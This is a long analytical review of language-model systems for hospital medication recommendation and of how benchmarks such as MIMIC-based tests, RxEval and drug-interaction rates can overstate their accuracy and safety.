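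The input covers the current visit and the one before it. For the earlier visit, it includes the codes and the drugs. For the current visit, it includes the codes and four items that GPT-3.5 extracts from the discharge summary: the history of the present illness, past illnesses, allergies, and the drugs the patient was taking on admission. The summary also contains the discharge medicines, because doctors write it at the end of the stay, and these would give away part of the answer. The team had GPT-3.5 extract the discharge medicines separately in order to exclude them.

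On the MIMIC-III test patients, LAMO recommended 23.7 drugs on average and reached an F1 of 0.629, against 0.579 for RAREMed, the best older model. About 15 of LAMO's 24 drugs were in the record, and it missed about eight others that were. RAREMed matched about 14. Training corrected the length of the list, but the gain over RAREMed was roughly one more matching drug per patient.

"Overprescribing" here means recommending more drugs than Boston doctors ordered between 2001 and 2012. LAMO stopped doing this, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the patients needed all the drugs those doctors ordered.

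With the long disease titles instead of the concise names, LAMO's F1 was only 0.600, which removes more than half of its lead over RAREMed. The notes matter even more. When Zhao and colleagues removed the four items one at a time, leaving out the drugs taken on admission reduced accuracy most. Patients took about ten drugs on admission on average, and hospital doctors often continue them. The admission list helped especially with psychiatric drugs, because the diagnosis codes often omit a long-standing depression that explains an antidepressant. But the same list would include Mrs Hale's metformin.

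Removing the allergies made little difference, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the many patients whose allergy field is blank. F1 also counts every wrong drug equally, so a model could ignore every allergy and its F1 would fall very little.

Without notes, language models lose their advantage over the older systems. When Fan and colleagues removed the notes from FLAME, it scored an F1 of 0.569, slightly below RAREMed's 0.578. Kang and colleagues tested every system without notes, and RAREMed again scored higher than FLAME, at 0.697 to 0.678.

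### Later years and other hospitals

Zhao and colleagues trained LAMO only on MIMIC-III and then tested it on MIMIC-IV admissions from four periods between 2008 and 2019. Every model became less accurate over time, but LAMO stayed ahead and its lead over RAREMed grew. They plot the declines but don't give numbers. During these years the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes, which is a serious problem for a model that reads code numbers but less so for one that reads names.

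Some of the decline may not reflect changes in medicine or coding. The average recorded list shrank from 14.4 drugs in the first period to 9.5 in the last, whereas the training patients had about 23. A model that kept recommending 23 drugs could not score above 0.58 on the last group, even if its list contained every recorded drug. The first period may also share patients with the training data, which would inflate that period's score and make the later fall look steeper. The last period has only 538 patients.

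All the models also did worse on the hospitals in eICU. LAMO was again the most accurate, but GPT-4 came second with no additional training. The older models had beaten GPT-4 in Boston because they had learned Boston's prescribing, and that advantage did not carry over to other hospitals.

LAMO can partly handle drugs it was not trained on. When it was trained on one drug and tested on another, it did well if both belonged to the same group, such as psychiatric drugs, and less well if they belonged to different groups.

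### Distillation: passing the skill to a smaller model

Hospitals often want to run such systems on their own computers for privacy, but many cannot host a model with billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues designed LEADER for this problem. They first train a language model, the teacher, with the scoring layer described above. They then train a much smaller network, the student, which reads code numbers instead of text. In this second step, called distillation, the student learns to match both the recorded prescriptions and the teacher's internal representation of the same patient. Only the student runs in the hospital, and for first-time patients it uses details such as age in place of the missing drug history.

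Liu and colleagues report that LEADER beat earlier systems on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, but two other teams could not confirm this. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, its F1 was 0.535, below RAREMed, MICRON, GAMENet and COGNet. It had the highest precision, 0.68, but listed only 16 drugs per visit, so a lower cutoff for including a drug might have improved its F1. Zhao and colleagues note that they tested patients' earlier visits, while Liu and colleagues tested only the last visit of patients with several. Kang and colleagues also found LEADER behind RAREMed, at 0.665 against 0.697.

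### FLAME: editing the list with reinforcement learning

LAMO evaluates each drug without considering the others. FLAME, which Fan and colleagues published later in 2025, starts with a similar yes-or-no filter, then adds a second stage that processes the whole list. This stage receives the filtered list twice, first with an instruction to add drugs and then with an instruction to remove them. The program applies both sets of edits.

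The team trained the second stage with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a reward makes the better ones more likely. For each patient, the model writes several versions of its edits. Training then favours the versions that score above the group's average. The difficulty is that one reward for a whole version does not show which edits were good. FLAME therefore also scores the list after every edit:

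list score = Jaccard similarity − α × DDI rate − β × share of drugs outside the vocabulary

The extra reward for an edit is the change in this score. These changes add up to the difference in score between the final list and the original, so the extra reward speeds up learning without changing which final list is best.

Suppose the filter again proposes furosemide, insulin, lisinopril and metformin for Mrs Hale. This list has a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 with her recorded prescription. Adding heparin raises the similarity to 0.60, a reward of 0.20. Adding warfarin instead lowers it to 0.33, a penalty of 0.07. Removing metformin from the original list raises it to 0.50, a reward of 0.10.

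The DDI term can discourage the model from removing metformin, though. One of the list's six drug pairs, furosemide and lisinopril, is flagged. Without metformin, only three pairs remain, so the DDI rate doubles from 0.17 to 0.33 even though the list is safer for the patient. If α were above 0.6, the higher DDI rate would lower the reward by more than the better match raised it, and training would push the model to keep metformin.

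FLAME reached an F1 of 0.641 on MIMIC-III, against 0.629 for LAMO. The filter alone scored 0.635, so the second stage, which made about two edits per patient, added only 0.006. Fan and colleagues consider the second stage mainly useful for control, because raising α lowers the interaction rate, which the filter alone cannot do. They also report that it edited 28 lists containing piperacillin and got 89% of the edits right. In one example, it replaced piperacillin with cefepime, the drug the doctor had ordered. Such a swap may improve the score without improving the treatment, because the two antibiotics are close substitutes.

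FLAME's lead over LAMO may come mainly from the underlying model. FLAME uses a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training, and LAMO uses the older Llama 2. When Fan and colleagues rebuilt FLAME on Llama 2, its F1 was 0.617, lower than LAMO's.

### RES-MR: explanations and a personal risk limit

LAMO and FLAME produce drug lists without explanations. *RES-MR* (2026) writes an explanation before its list and tries to adapt its caution to each patient. It uses the same medical version of Llama 3.1 as FLAME and is trained in two stages.

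In the first stage, a program looks up the patient's diagnoses, procedures and notes in PrimeKG, a public database that links diseases and drugs by relations such as "indication" and "contraindication". GPT-5, the teacher model, then receives the patient's codes and notes, the retrieved facts and the recorded prescription, and writes a step-by-step explanation connecting the patient's condition to the drugs. The smaller model learns to write both the explanation and the drug list. For new patients, it receives the retrieved facts but not the prescription.

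Before the second stage, reinforcement learning, a separate network learns two vectors for each drug. One places the drug near the conditions it treats, and the other places it near the conditions that make it unsuitable. For each patient, the system averages the second vectors of the drugs that the retrieved facts mark as contraindicated. A drug's risk is its similarity to that average.

The system then sets a personal risk limit from the patient's earlier drugs. The limit is the lowest value that at least 90% of those drugs do not exceed. The reward has two parts:

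- The benefit is the Jaccard similarity with the recorded prescription, plus a bonus for drugs that resemble those indicated for the patient.
- The cost is the DDI rate, plus the average amount by which the drugs exceed the patient's risk limit.

The reward is (1 − ρ) × benefit − ρ × cost. The designers meant ρ, the weight on safety, to stay low until the model became accurate. With the starting settings, however, ρ rises only from 0.45 when the average Jaccard is zero to 0.52 when it is 0.28, the system's final score, so safety has about the same weight throughout. A list with an invented drug gets a fixed score of −100.

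The model writes four lists for each patient. As a further safeguard, the system caps the reward of any list containing a drug over the risk limit at one standard deviation above the average reward of the four. Such a list can therefore still get a higher reward than a safe one if it matches the record better.

The researchers compared the system with 13 others on the full MIMIC-III vocabulary of 593 drugs, so the scores are lower than those above. The language models all used the same base model.

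| System | Jaccard | F1 | DDI rate | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | 0.221 | 0.347 | 10.5% | 0.148 |
| LAMO | 0.251 | 0.371 | 11.2% | 0.143 |
| FLAME | 0.260 | 0.388 | 12.9% | 0.137 |
| *RES-MR* | 0.280 | 0.418 | 10.3% | 0.127 |

On MIMIC-IV, the system's Jaccard was 0.253, against 0.240 for FLAME, although it had only light extra training there and the other systems had full training. The gains in accuracy look real, and the explanations seem to help, since Jaccard on MIMIC-III fell to 0.241 without the explanation stage. The safety claims are less convincing. The risk score measures how far a list exceeds the same personal limits that the system was trained to respect, so the system should do well on it.

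#### Did the teacher explain or justify?

GPT-5 received the recorded prescription before it wrote the explanations, so its task was to justify drugs someone had already chosen. If a doctor had wrongly continued Mrs Hale's metformin, GPT-5 would have had to justify that too, and the smaller model would have learned from that justification.

Giving GPT-5 the recorded drug list has a practical benefit. Without training for this task, GPT-5 disagrees with the record so often that, if it had not seen the list, its explanations would often have supported drugs that were not on it. The smaller model would then have learned explanations that contradicted its own recommendations. But an explanation can be consistent with the list without giving the reason a drug is suitable.

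To check the explanations, the researchers had three people with medical or pharmaceutical backgrounds compare different systems' outputs for 50 patients without knowing which system had produced which. The raters preferred those of *RES-MR*. GPT-5, which had written the training explanations, also served as a judge. The raters and GPT-5 judged how reasonable and checkable the explanations seemed, and a well-written justification can do well on those criteria.

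In one of the paper's examples, the system recommends neostigmine and glycopyrronium, which are used to reverse muscle relaxants, and gives as its reason that the patient had been on a heart-lung machine. Patients need these drugs because of the muscle relaxants they receive during surgery, not because of the machine. The drugs may well have been right, but a doctor who checked the system's reasoning would be checking whether the patient had been on the machine rather than whether they had received muscle relaxants.

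The direct test would be to train a second version with a teacher that had not seen the prescription and have clinicians look for false reasons in both versions. The researchers ran eight ablations, removing one component at a time, but none included this comparison.

#### Is past treatment a measure of tolerance?

The record has no field for how much risk a patient can bear, so the researchers use the drugs a patient has already taken as a proxy. This makes some sense, since a patient who has taken warfarin safely for years under supervision is probably a better candidate for it than one who has never had it.

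The calculation is flawed because it treats every past drug as one the patient tolerated. For example, suppose Mrs Hale's kidneys have failed and the system gives her earlier drugs these risks: furosemide 0.2, levofloxacin 0.3, lisinopril 0.5 and metformin 0.8. Covering three of the four drugs would reach only 75%, which is too few, so the limit must cover all four and becomes 0.8. The system penalizes only drugs whose risk exceeds the limit, so it would penalize a new drug with a risk of 0.85 but not metformin.

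For any patient with fewer than ten past drugs, the risk limit equals the risk of the most dangerous one. Most patients in MIMIC-III have more than that, and for them up to a tenth of the earlier drugs lie above the limit. A drug that once caused a bad reaction raises the limit as much as one that caused no trouble. Sicker patients, who tend to receive riskier drugs, may also have looser limits, although the researchers intended tighter ones for frail patients. A first-time patient has no past drugs from which to calculate a limit.

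The Jaccard term still discourages metformin during training if the doctors had stopped it. The personal limit seems to have had only a small effect on the results. Removing both the risk term and the bonus for suitable drugs raised the DDI rate from 10.3% to 11.0% and lowered Jaccard from 0.280 to 0.271. When the ordinary Jaccard and DDI terms were removed instead, the DDI rate rose to 13.9%. Most of the measured improvement in safety therefore came from the same kind of interaction penalty that SafeDrug used in 2021.

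### Borderline and rarely prescribed drugs

Two other systems from 2026 use language models for only part of the problem. GiantMed, by Lv and colleagues, leaves most decisions to an older model and uses Qwen3-8B, without further training, to revise the scores of drugs that the older model rates between 0.3 and 0.7. The prompt includes the three most similar past patients and any known interactions among these drugs. On MIMIC-III, this raised the Jaccard score of SafeDrug from 0.506 to 0.533, and that of MedAlign, the strongest older model in the study, from 0.539 to 0.566.

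The gain came from the past patients. Without them, Qwen's revisions lowered both models' scores, to 0.488 and 0.533. In one case that the study presents as a success, the patient had MRSA, a resistant bacterium, and Qwen raised the score of piperacillin-tazobactam from 0.42 to 0.70 because doctors had given it to two similar patients. The doctors may have been treating another infection, but this antibiotic does not work against MRSA, so the reasoning is wrong if the drug was meant to treat it.

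Models also perform poorly on drugs that appear only a few times in the training data. Kang and colleagues sorted the drug classes in MIMIC-III into four groups by frequency. On the rarest quarter, SafeDrug's F1 was 0.023 and RAREMed's was 0.052, while GPT-5 reached 0.097 without task-specific training. General medical knowledge seems to help most with drugs that are rare in the hospital's records.

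GenRxR creates extra training data. For each drug class, GPT-4o picks the most plausible candidate from three random patients who never received it, then rewrites that patient's record as if the doctors had prescribed it. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trains on the real and rewritten records and learns to list the rarest drugs first. On the rarest quarter of drugs, GenRxR's F1 was 0.206, against 0.158 for COGNet, the best of the other systems. Across all drugs, it scored 0.689, slightly below RAREMed's 0.697.

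To check the invented records, the team mixed 50 of them with 50 real ones and asked a licensed expert to tell them apart. The expert was right 45% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. This shows that the records look realistic, but it does not establish that the drugs suit the patients. In one example, GPT-4o had to add a common painkiller to the record of a woman who had given birth, and it added an abnormal fetal heartbeat and a caesarean section to go with it, whereas real prescribing starts from the patient's condition.

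## Do the benchmarks test the decision a prescriber makes?

A doctor who writes an order knows what has happened to the patient so far and must choose a particular drug, dose and route. The usual benchmark gives a model information from the whole hospital stay, including its end, and asks for a single list of drugs or drug classes covering every order. Its scores are therefore limited evidence of how well a model would prescribe.

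### Diagnoses nobody had made yet

When Mrs Hale arrives for her third visit, the admitting doctor sees a swollen leg and has to work out the cause. A benchmark's input includes the ICD code for a blood clot, because coders assign the codes after discharge. If she caught a chest infection on day six, the input would include that code too, and a model would get credit for recommending an antibiotic that nobody had a reason to order on day one.

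Some codes nearly identify a patient's drugs. ICD-10 has codes for long-term use of insulin and of anticoagulants, and one for a fall in platelets caused by heparin, which only a patient who has received heparin can have. Procedure codes can also reveal drugs, since a code for open-heart surgery points to a set of anaesthetics.

Diagnosis codes typically have no timestamps, as Albu and colleagues note, so researchers can't limit the input to what was known at a given moment. Coders also leave conditions out, overstate them, or record a suspected disease that doctors later ruled out. A hospital using the model has to prepare the data exactly as the researchers did, but final codes don't exist while the patient is still on the ward. The hospital would have to supply the doctors' provisional diagnoses instead, and a score based on final codes doesn't show how accurate the model would be with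 those.

Zhao and colleagues found that LAMO's accuracy dropped significantly without the diagnosis and procedure codes. They concluded that a language model cannot work out a patient's condition from the notes alone. That may be true, but the codes also include events from later in the stay, so part of the drop may come from losing information a prescriber would not yet have had.

Patient selection can also introduce hindsight. Albu and colleagues warn against selecting patients by later events, for example by excluding those who died. A benchmark that keeps only patients with several visits does something similar, because everyone in it survived the first stay and came back. Testing a model on those first stays therefore leaves out patients who died during them.

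### How much later knowledge helps

Zhu, Li and Mao measured this effect for diagnosis in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026). They wrote four descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. Four open language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Microsoft's Phi-4) read one description at a time and picked the most likely of 50 diagnosis groups. The table gives the models' average accuracy with the full text and after the researchers deleted the words that name diagnoses.

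| What the models read | Full text | Diagnosis words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Emergency department's first assessment, plus allergies and past and family history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the kind benchmarks use, which a language model wrote from the hospital record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% | 41.7% |

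The benchmark-style summary is supposed to describe the patient before admission, yet it raised accuracy by 14 points over the record made on arrival. Deleting the diagnosis words did not change the gap. The remaining clues include symptoms and synonyms that a list of disease names misses, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the patient mentioned black stools on arrival or a doctor who already knew about the bleeding chose to record them.

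MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival record lacks the patient's own account of the illness, which any doctor would have asked for. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The finding seems solid, because Zhu and colleagues first noticed the gap while exploring the data, then set a rule before repeating the test on 1,091 other patients, where the gaps were 11 and 18 points.

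They also tested six agents, models that could order examinations before deciding. The agents scored 7 points higher with the benchmark-style summary and 12.5 points higher with the discharge text, but their ranking barely changed. A benchmark that includes hindsight may therefore still rank models roughly correctly while overstating how well they would do at the bedside.

The audit covers diagnosis, not prescribing, so it doesn't measure how much hindsight adds to a medication score. But LAMO, FLAME and *RES-MR* all use the same text, the history of the present illness from the discharge summary. They also receive codes for the final diagnoses, which the models in the audit had to predict.

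### When a class counts as a match

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system's score depends on whether the benchmark compares drugs or ATC-3 classes. In the paper's system, SEMPA, one copy of a language model drafts a prescription and another criticises it over several rounds. On 100 MIMIC-IV admissions, SEMPA had a Jaccard of 0.31 when drug names had to match exactly. When any drug in the right ATC-3 class counted, its F1 was 0.73, which corresponds to a Jaccard of about 0.57.

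SEMPA's class-level F1 was 57.7% higher than SafeDrug's 0.463, but its F1 on exact drug names would be only about 0.48. SafeDrug gains nothing from class-level matching because it already predicts classes, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the 57.7% is not an improvement under one strict protocol. Another of their results suggests that class-level matching is very generous. Reflexion, a language-model agent that criticises and revises its own answers, matched almost no drug names (Jaccard 0.01) but still had a class-level F1 of 0.515, higher than SafeDrug's.

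A model can get a good overlap score without tailoring its list to the patient. Jiang and colleagues found that GAMENet, one of the older networks, recommended nearly the same 25 drugs for almost all 100 patients. The list had no antibiotic, even for a patient with pneumonia from a resistant bacterium. GAMENet's Jaccard score was still 0.301, against 0.312 for SEMPA, probably because many hospital patients receive the same painkillers, laxatives and fluids. Two language models used as judges also rated GAMENet's prescriptions at least as acceptable overall as those of the other older networks. The fixed list may be a fault of this run, which used default settings, but nobody would have noticed it from the scores.

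### RxEval: one question for each prescribing moment

The RxEval benchmark, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, has a model pick the next orders at one moment in an admission. The model reads the patient's background and a timeline of laboratory results, scans, procedures and earlier orders up to that moment.

Language models from the GPT-5 series built most of the benchmark. They first sorted the drugs ordered at each moment into new drugs prompted by something in the hospital timeline, drugs continued from home, and routine orders such as vitamins. Chen and colleagues kept only the moments that included at least one drug of the first kind.

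For each drug the doctors ordered, a model then wrote a chain of reasoning from facts in the record to the order. One of Chen and colleagues' examples resembles Mrs Hale's pneumonia. A scan shows an infected lung, so the patient needs an antibiotic. A penicillin allergy rules out that family of drugs, kidney failure affects the dose, and the chain ends at levofloxacin. A second model call checked that every fact was in the record and that the reasoning was sound. If a chain still failed after three new attempts, Chen and colleagues dropped the moment.

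The wrong options, called distractors, are made by breaking a step in the chain. Amoxicillin-clavulanate is a standard treatment for this pneumonia, so a model that skips the allergy step would naturally choose it. It is a good distractor because only someone who has noticed the allergy can reject it. Nitrofurantoin would be a poor one because it doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient. A further model call removed distractors that were too easy to reject or that the record didn't clearly rule out.

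Filtering 11,257 candidate moments left 1,547 questions, which cover 584 patients and 969 drugs. Questions have an average of seven options, two of them correct, and 45% have more than one correct answer. The model isn't told how many to pick.

A licensed physician checked 95 distractors from 19 of the questions and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, three debatable and none appropriate. This is reassuring, but it is one person's opinion on about 1% of the distractors. With five distractors per question, if 3% of distractors are debatable, about 15% of questions would contain one, and a model that picks it fails the strictest measure.

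#### How the models scored

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models without any extra training. An exact match means the model picked all the correct options and nothing else. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
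| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 |
| MedGemma-27B (open, medical) | 16.7 | 55.3 | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 1.4 | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, as the best exact match, but GPT-5 scores 48.7% in the full results. Even GPT-5 got more than half of the prescriptions at least partly wrong. Choosing at random gives an F1 of 31, so the F1 scores make the models look better than they are.

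Gemini picks more options than GPT-5, so it misses fewer of the drugs the doctors prescribed but adds more that they didn't. Picking fewer options helps GPT-5 when only one is correct. It got 69% of those questions exactly right, but only 6% of questions with seven or more correct drugs.

General medical knowledge is not enough for a high score on RxEval. GPT-4o scores over 89% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, but its F1 on RxEval is 58.9. Three models with extra medical training beat the matching general models by only one or two points. Newer general models improved a lot, from 58.9 for GPT-4o to 71.8 for GPT-5, and from 70.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5. The scores cover 16 models available in spring 2026, none of them from Anthropic.

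Most models scored lower late in a stay, when the timeline has about 31 entries, than early in it, when there are about eight. F1 fell by 5.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stayed level for GPT-5.

#### What the strongest models got wrong

Chen and colleagues describe four mistakes by the two newest commercial models. In two of them, the model missed information plainly written in the record. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high, at 151 mg/dL.

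In the other two cases, the model had the facts but drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.4 ordered intravenous magnesium for a patient with a blood creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, which indicates poor kidney function, and the kidneys clear magnesium from the body. Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered labetalol, a blood pressure drug, for a patient whose pressure was high because of alcohol withdrawal.

To find out why models miss allergies, the team collected every question in which Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked a drug the patient was allergic to. There were 70 for one model and 67 for the other, more than 4% of all questions for each. When the team asked these questions again with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt, the model no longer picked a drug on the list in 117 of the 137 cases (85.4%).

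The models could evidently identify which drugs to avoid but had failed to use allergy information thousands of words earlier. This is encouraging, because a hospital can repeat an allergy list automatically. But the experiment reran only the failures, so it doesn't show whether the reminder also made the models reject suitable drugs for other patients. A model that avoided the allergy may also have chosen the wrong drug. Even with the reminder, 20 patients would have been given a drug they were allergic to. The test did not include GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

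#### What RxEval still leaves out

The correct answers are still the orders that doctors wrote, which may not have been the best ones. Chen and colleagues also discarded any moment for which a GPT-5 model could not write a convincing reason. This probably removed some bad orders, but probably also some good ones whose reasons were never written down. The remaining questions cover only the prescribing that GPT-5 can explain, which could favour OpenAI's models. GPT-5 does have the best exact match, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best F1, so any advantage isn't obvious. Rebuilding the questions with another company's model would show whether there is one.

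The options include doses, but the questions don't really test dosing. The instructions for writing distractors forbid reusing a correct drug, so for Mrs Hale a model only has to identify heparin as the right drug and never has to choose between a preventive and a treatment dose.

RxEval also sets the time of each decision. Every question comes from a time when a doctor ordered something, so waiting to order and stopping a drug such as metformin are never correct answers. A doctor on a ward has to notice that a decision is due and make it without a short list of options that includes the right one.

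GPT-5 Mini's F1 fell from 71.3 to 63.9 without the timeline, and to 62.9 without the patient's background. Both are about twice the score for random choice. Chen and colleagues removed one part at a time, so it isn't clear how well a model would do with only the options.

Some hindsight may also remain, because the instructions for extracting the patient's background allowed GPT-5-Chat to include home medicines from the account of the hospital stay if it judged that the patient had been taking them before admission.

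The most important gap for longitudinal records is that RxEval's 584 patients contribute only 587 admissions, so almost all have only one. RxEval follows a patient closely from hour to hour, but earlier visits appear only as past illnesses and home medicines in a note. The older benchmarks include earlier visits but leave out hourly changes. A test of Mrs Hale's metformin decision would have to include both, because the danger comes from the combination of an old prescription and a new kidney result.

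### One system, several scores

LAMO's score, like SafeDrug's, depends on who prepared the data. It fell by almost half when another team tested the system. Such differences between teams' results for the same system are often larger than the differences between systems.

| System | Who ran the test | Data | Drugs or classes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | Yang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 131 classes | 0.52 |
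| SafeDrug | Zhao and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 151 drugs | 0.346 |
| SafeDrug | Jiang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, 100 admissions | 131 classes | 0.307 |
| SafeDrug | *RES-MR* | MIMIC-III | 593 drugs | 0.221 |
| LAMO | Zhao and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 151 drugs | 0.470 |
| LAMO | *RES-MR* | MIMIC-III | 593 drugs | 0.251 |

The longer list of drugs is only one possible reason for LAMO's fall. *RES-MR* kept every drug because real hospitals use them all, and it warns that its results are not comparable with earlier work. It also rebuilt LAMO on a medical version of Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, and scored only each patient's last visit, whereas Zhao and colleagues included earlier ones. The recorded prescriptions differed too, averaging about 15 drugs in one paper and 23 in the other. The two papers don't show how much each change contributed.

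The ranking of the systems also changes between tests. RAREMed beat COGNet by 0.419 to 0.382 in Zhao and colleagues' test, but COGNet beat RAREMed by 0.238 to 0.224 in the *RES-MR* test. LAMO beat both systems in both tests, which is better evidence for LAMO than either of its scores.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Researchers also make mistakes when they turn notes into test material. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) examined this in 400 questions about the charts of 43 MIMIC-IV patients. The questions ask, for example, whether a patient currently has a condition or had it in the past. Automatic text processing produced the reference answers, and physicians corrected 54 of them. When Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 of the questions, 56% had defective reference answers. In eight questions, the reference answer attributed to the patient a disease that the notes list under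 family history.

Stinard built both the benchmark and the system it was meant to test, and did this audit alone, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. In a separate check of 100 answers that included outside physicians, agreement among the three raters was limited, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some questions may have no single correct answer.

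Medication benchmarks partly avoid this problem because their answers come from the table of orders, not from interpreted text. Their inputs are more prone to it, since both LAMO and RxEval use a language model to extract allergies and home medicines from notes. If the extraction attributed a mother's penicillin allergy to the patient, RxEval's later checks would not catch the error, because they compare each option with the extracted profile, not the original note. A model that correctly ignored the false allergy would then lose marks. GPT-5-Chat probably makes fewer such errors than the older text processing behind ClinicalBench, but Chen and colleagues report no check of the extracted profiles.

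### Have the models seen these patients before?

If a commercial model's training data included MIMIC, despite the agreement that forbids researchers to share it, the model might recall a patient's prescription instead of working it out.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether three models (GLM-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) had memorised prescriptions from MIMIC-IV. They gave the models only the identification numbers of 100 patients and their admissions, and asked which drugs the patients had received. All three models refused every time in three rounds of questions. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not memorised the prescriptions.

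The test is too weak for that conclusion. A well-behaved model should refuse to answer whether or not it has seen the record, so a refusal does not show which is the case. The numbers are also a poor prompt, since a model that had memorized a discharge summary would be more likely to recall it from a distinctive passage than from an arbitrary number in a separate table. Jiang and colleagues also ran SEMPA on six models but questioned only two of those, plus one other model.

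It is more informative to compare patients the model may have seen in training with patients it cannot have seen. Zhu and colleagues did this for DiagGym, a model that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-IV to invent plausible test results for simulated patients. DiagGym's invented results kept 72% of the diagnostic information in the real ones for the audit's own patients, some of whom may have been in the training data, and 70% for patients held out of training. If DiagGym had been reproducing memorized records, the first figure should have been clearly higher, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

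When a commercial model's training data is secret, no one outside the company can identify which patients the model has not seen. The practical alternative is to test it on a hospital's private records from after its training ended. A large drop in accuracy from MIMIC to those records could mean that the model memorised MIMIC, or that the other hospital prescribes differently, as the fall in every model's accuracy on eICU suggests.

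## Does a low drug-interaction rate mean a safe prescription?

Jaccard similarity and F1 measure agreement with the patient's doctors. Papers on medication recommendation usually base claims of safety on a different metric, the drug-drug interaction (DDI) rate, which is the share of recommended drug pairs that an interaction list flags. How well a low rate indicates safety depends on the quality of that list and on how much of the patient's risk comes from interactions.

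### Where the flagged pairs come from

Most benchmarks take their drug pairs from TWOSIDES, which researchers built from side-effect reports that doctors, patients and drug companies send to the US Food and Drug Administration. Each report names the side effect and the drugs the patient was taking. For each pair of drugs, a program calculates the proportional reporting ratio, which is how often a side effect appears in reports on people taking both drugs divided by how often it appears in comparable reports. According to *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, a ratio of 2 means people taking both drugs report the side effect twice as often as people taking one. For example, the ratio is 2 if bleeding appears in 4% of the reports on the pair and 2% of the reports on the single drug.

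These shares are calculated from reports, and nobody files a report on the thousands of people who took both drugs without trouble, so the ratio doesn't give anyone's risk of bleeding. Publicity also distorts the reports. In 2006 the agency received more than 18,000 reports linking the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks, probably because the drug was in the news. Patients' illnesses distort the reports too. Kidney transplant patients often receive the antibiotic moxifloxacin, so it appears in many reports of kidney damage that it did not cause.

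The creators of TWOSIDES reduced this problem by comparing each report with others on patients who took similar drugs for similar reasons. On a set of associations they judged to be false, the method removed 57% of those due to the patient's illness and 49% of those due to another drug, so about half remained. They also looked for the predicted interactions in records from Stanford University Hospital, where they could test 596 interactions between drug classes. Of these, 395 coincided with a long-term change in a related laboratory result, and for 47 of the 395, the result also changed within 36 days of starting the combination. TWOSIDES therefore contains real interactions, but hospital records can mislead in the same way as reports, since sicker patients take more drugs. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* warns against treating the associations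 in TWOSIDES as causal, because most may never have been validated in a clinical study.

Curated lists draw on drug labels, trials and pharmacology, and often grade each interaction. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) combines more than 190,000 written statements about interactions with 3,779 measurements, taken from drug labels, of how much one drug changes the body's exposure to another. A prescriber who learns that one drug doubles exposure to another can halve the second drug's dose. TWOSIDES entries have no comparable measurement to guide prescribing. But only about one statement in fifty on the platform has a measurement, and the platform doesn't yet account for dose, route, timing or organ function.

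### How one database yields 448 pairs or 1,425

*Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* reports that TWOSIDES contains 645 drugs, 63,473 pairs and about 4.5 million associations between pairs and side effects. The database therefore links nearly a third of the 207,690 possible pairs to at least one side effect, and the linked pairs average 72 side effects each. *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases*, the Tatonetti Lab's description of its own database, states that fewer than a fifth of the associations are for side effects that neither drug clearly explains alone. In the rest, the pair merely has a higher score than the single drugs.

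An interaction list that flagged a third of all drug pairs would be useless, so researchers filter the interactions. For *DNMDR*, a recommendation system built on MIMIC-III, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the 40 types of side effect they judged most severe and grouped the drugs into ATC-3 classes. This left 448 flagged pairs among 131 classes, the same as in SafeDrug's data, while FLAME's data has 1,425 among 151 individual drugs. In *IngMamba*, an unfinished draft, Fan, Li and Zhu (2026) instead filter by frequency, keeping the most common side effects and the pairs that appear most often. This rule favours combinations that many people take and can drop a rare but deadly one.

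The choice of filter changes what a DDI rate means. The 448 pairs are 5.3% of all possible pairs of classes, and the 1,425 pairs are 12.6% of all possible pairs of drugs. A program that picked drugs at random would therefore score about 5% on the first benchmark and 13% on the second. A rate of 8% would look worse than chance on the first and much better than chance on the second.

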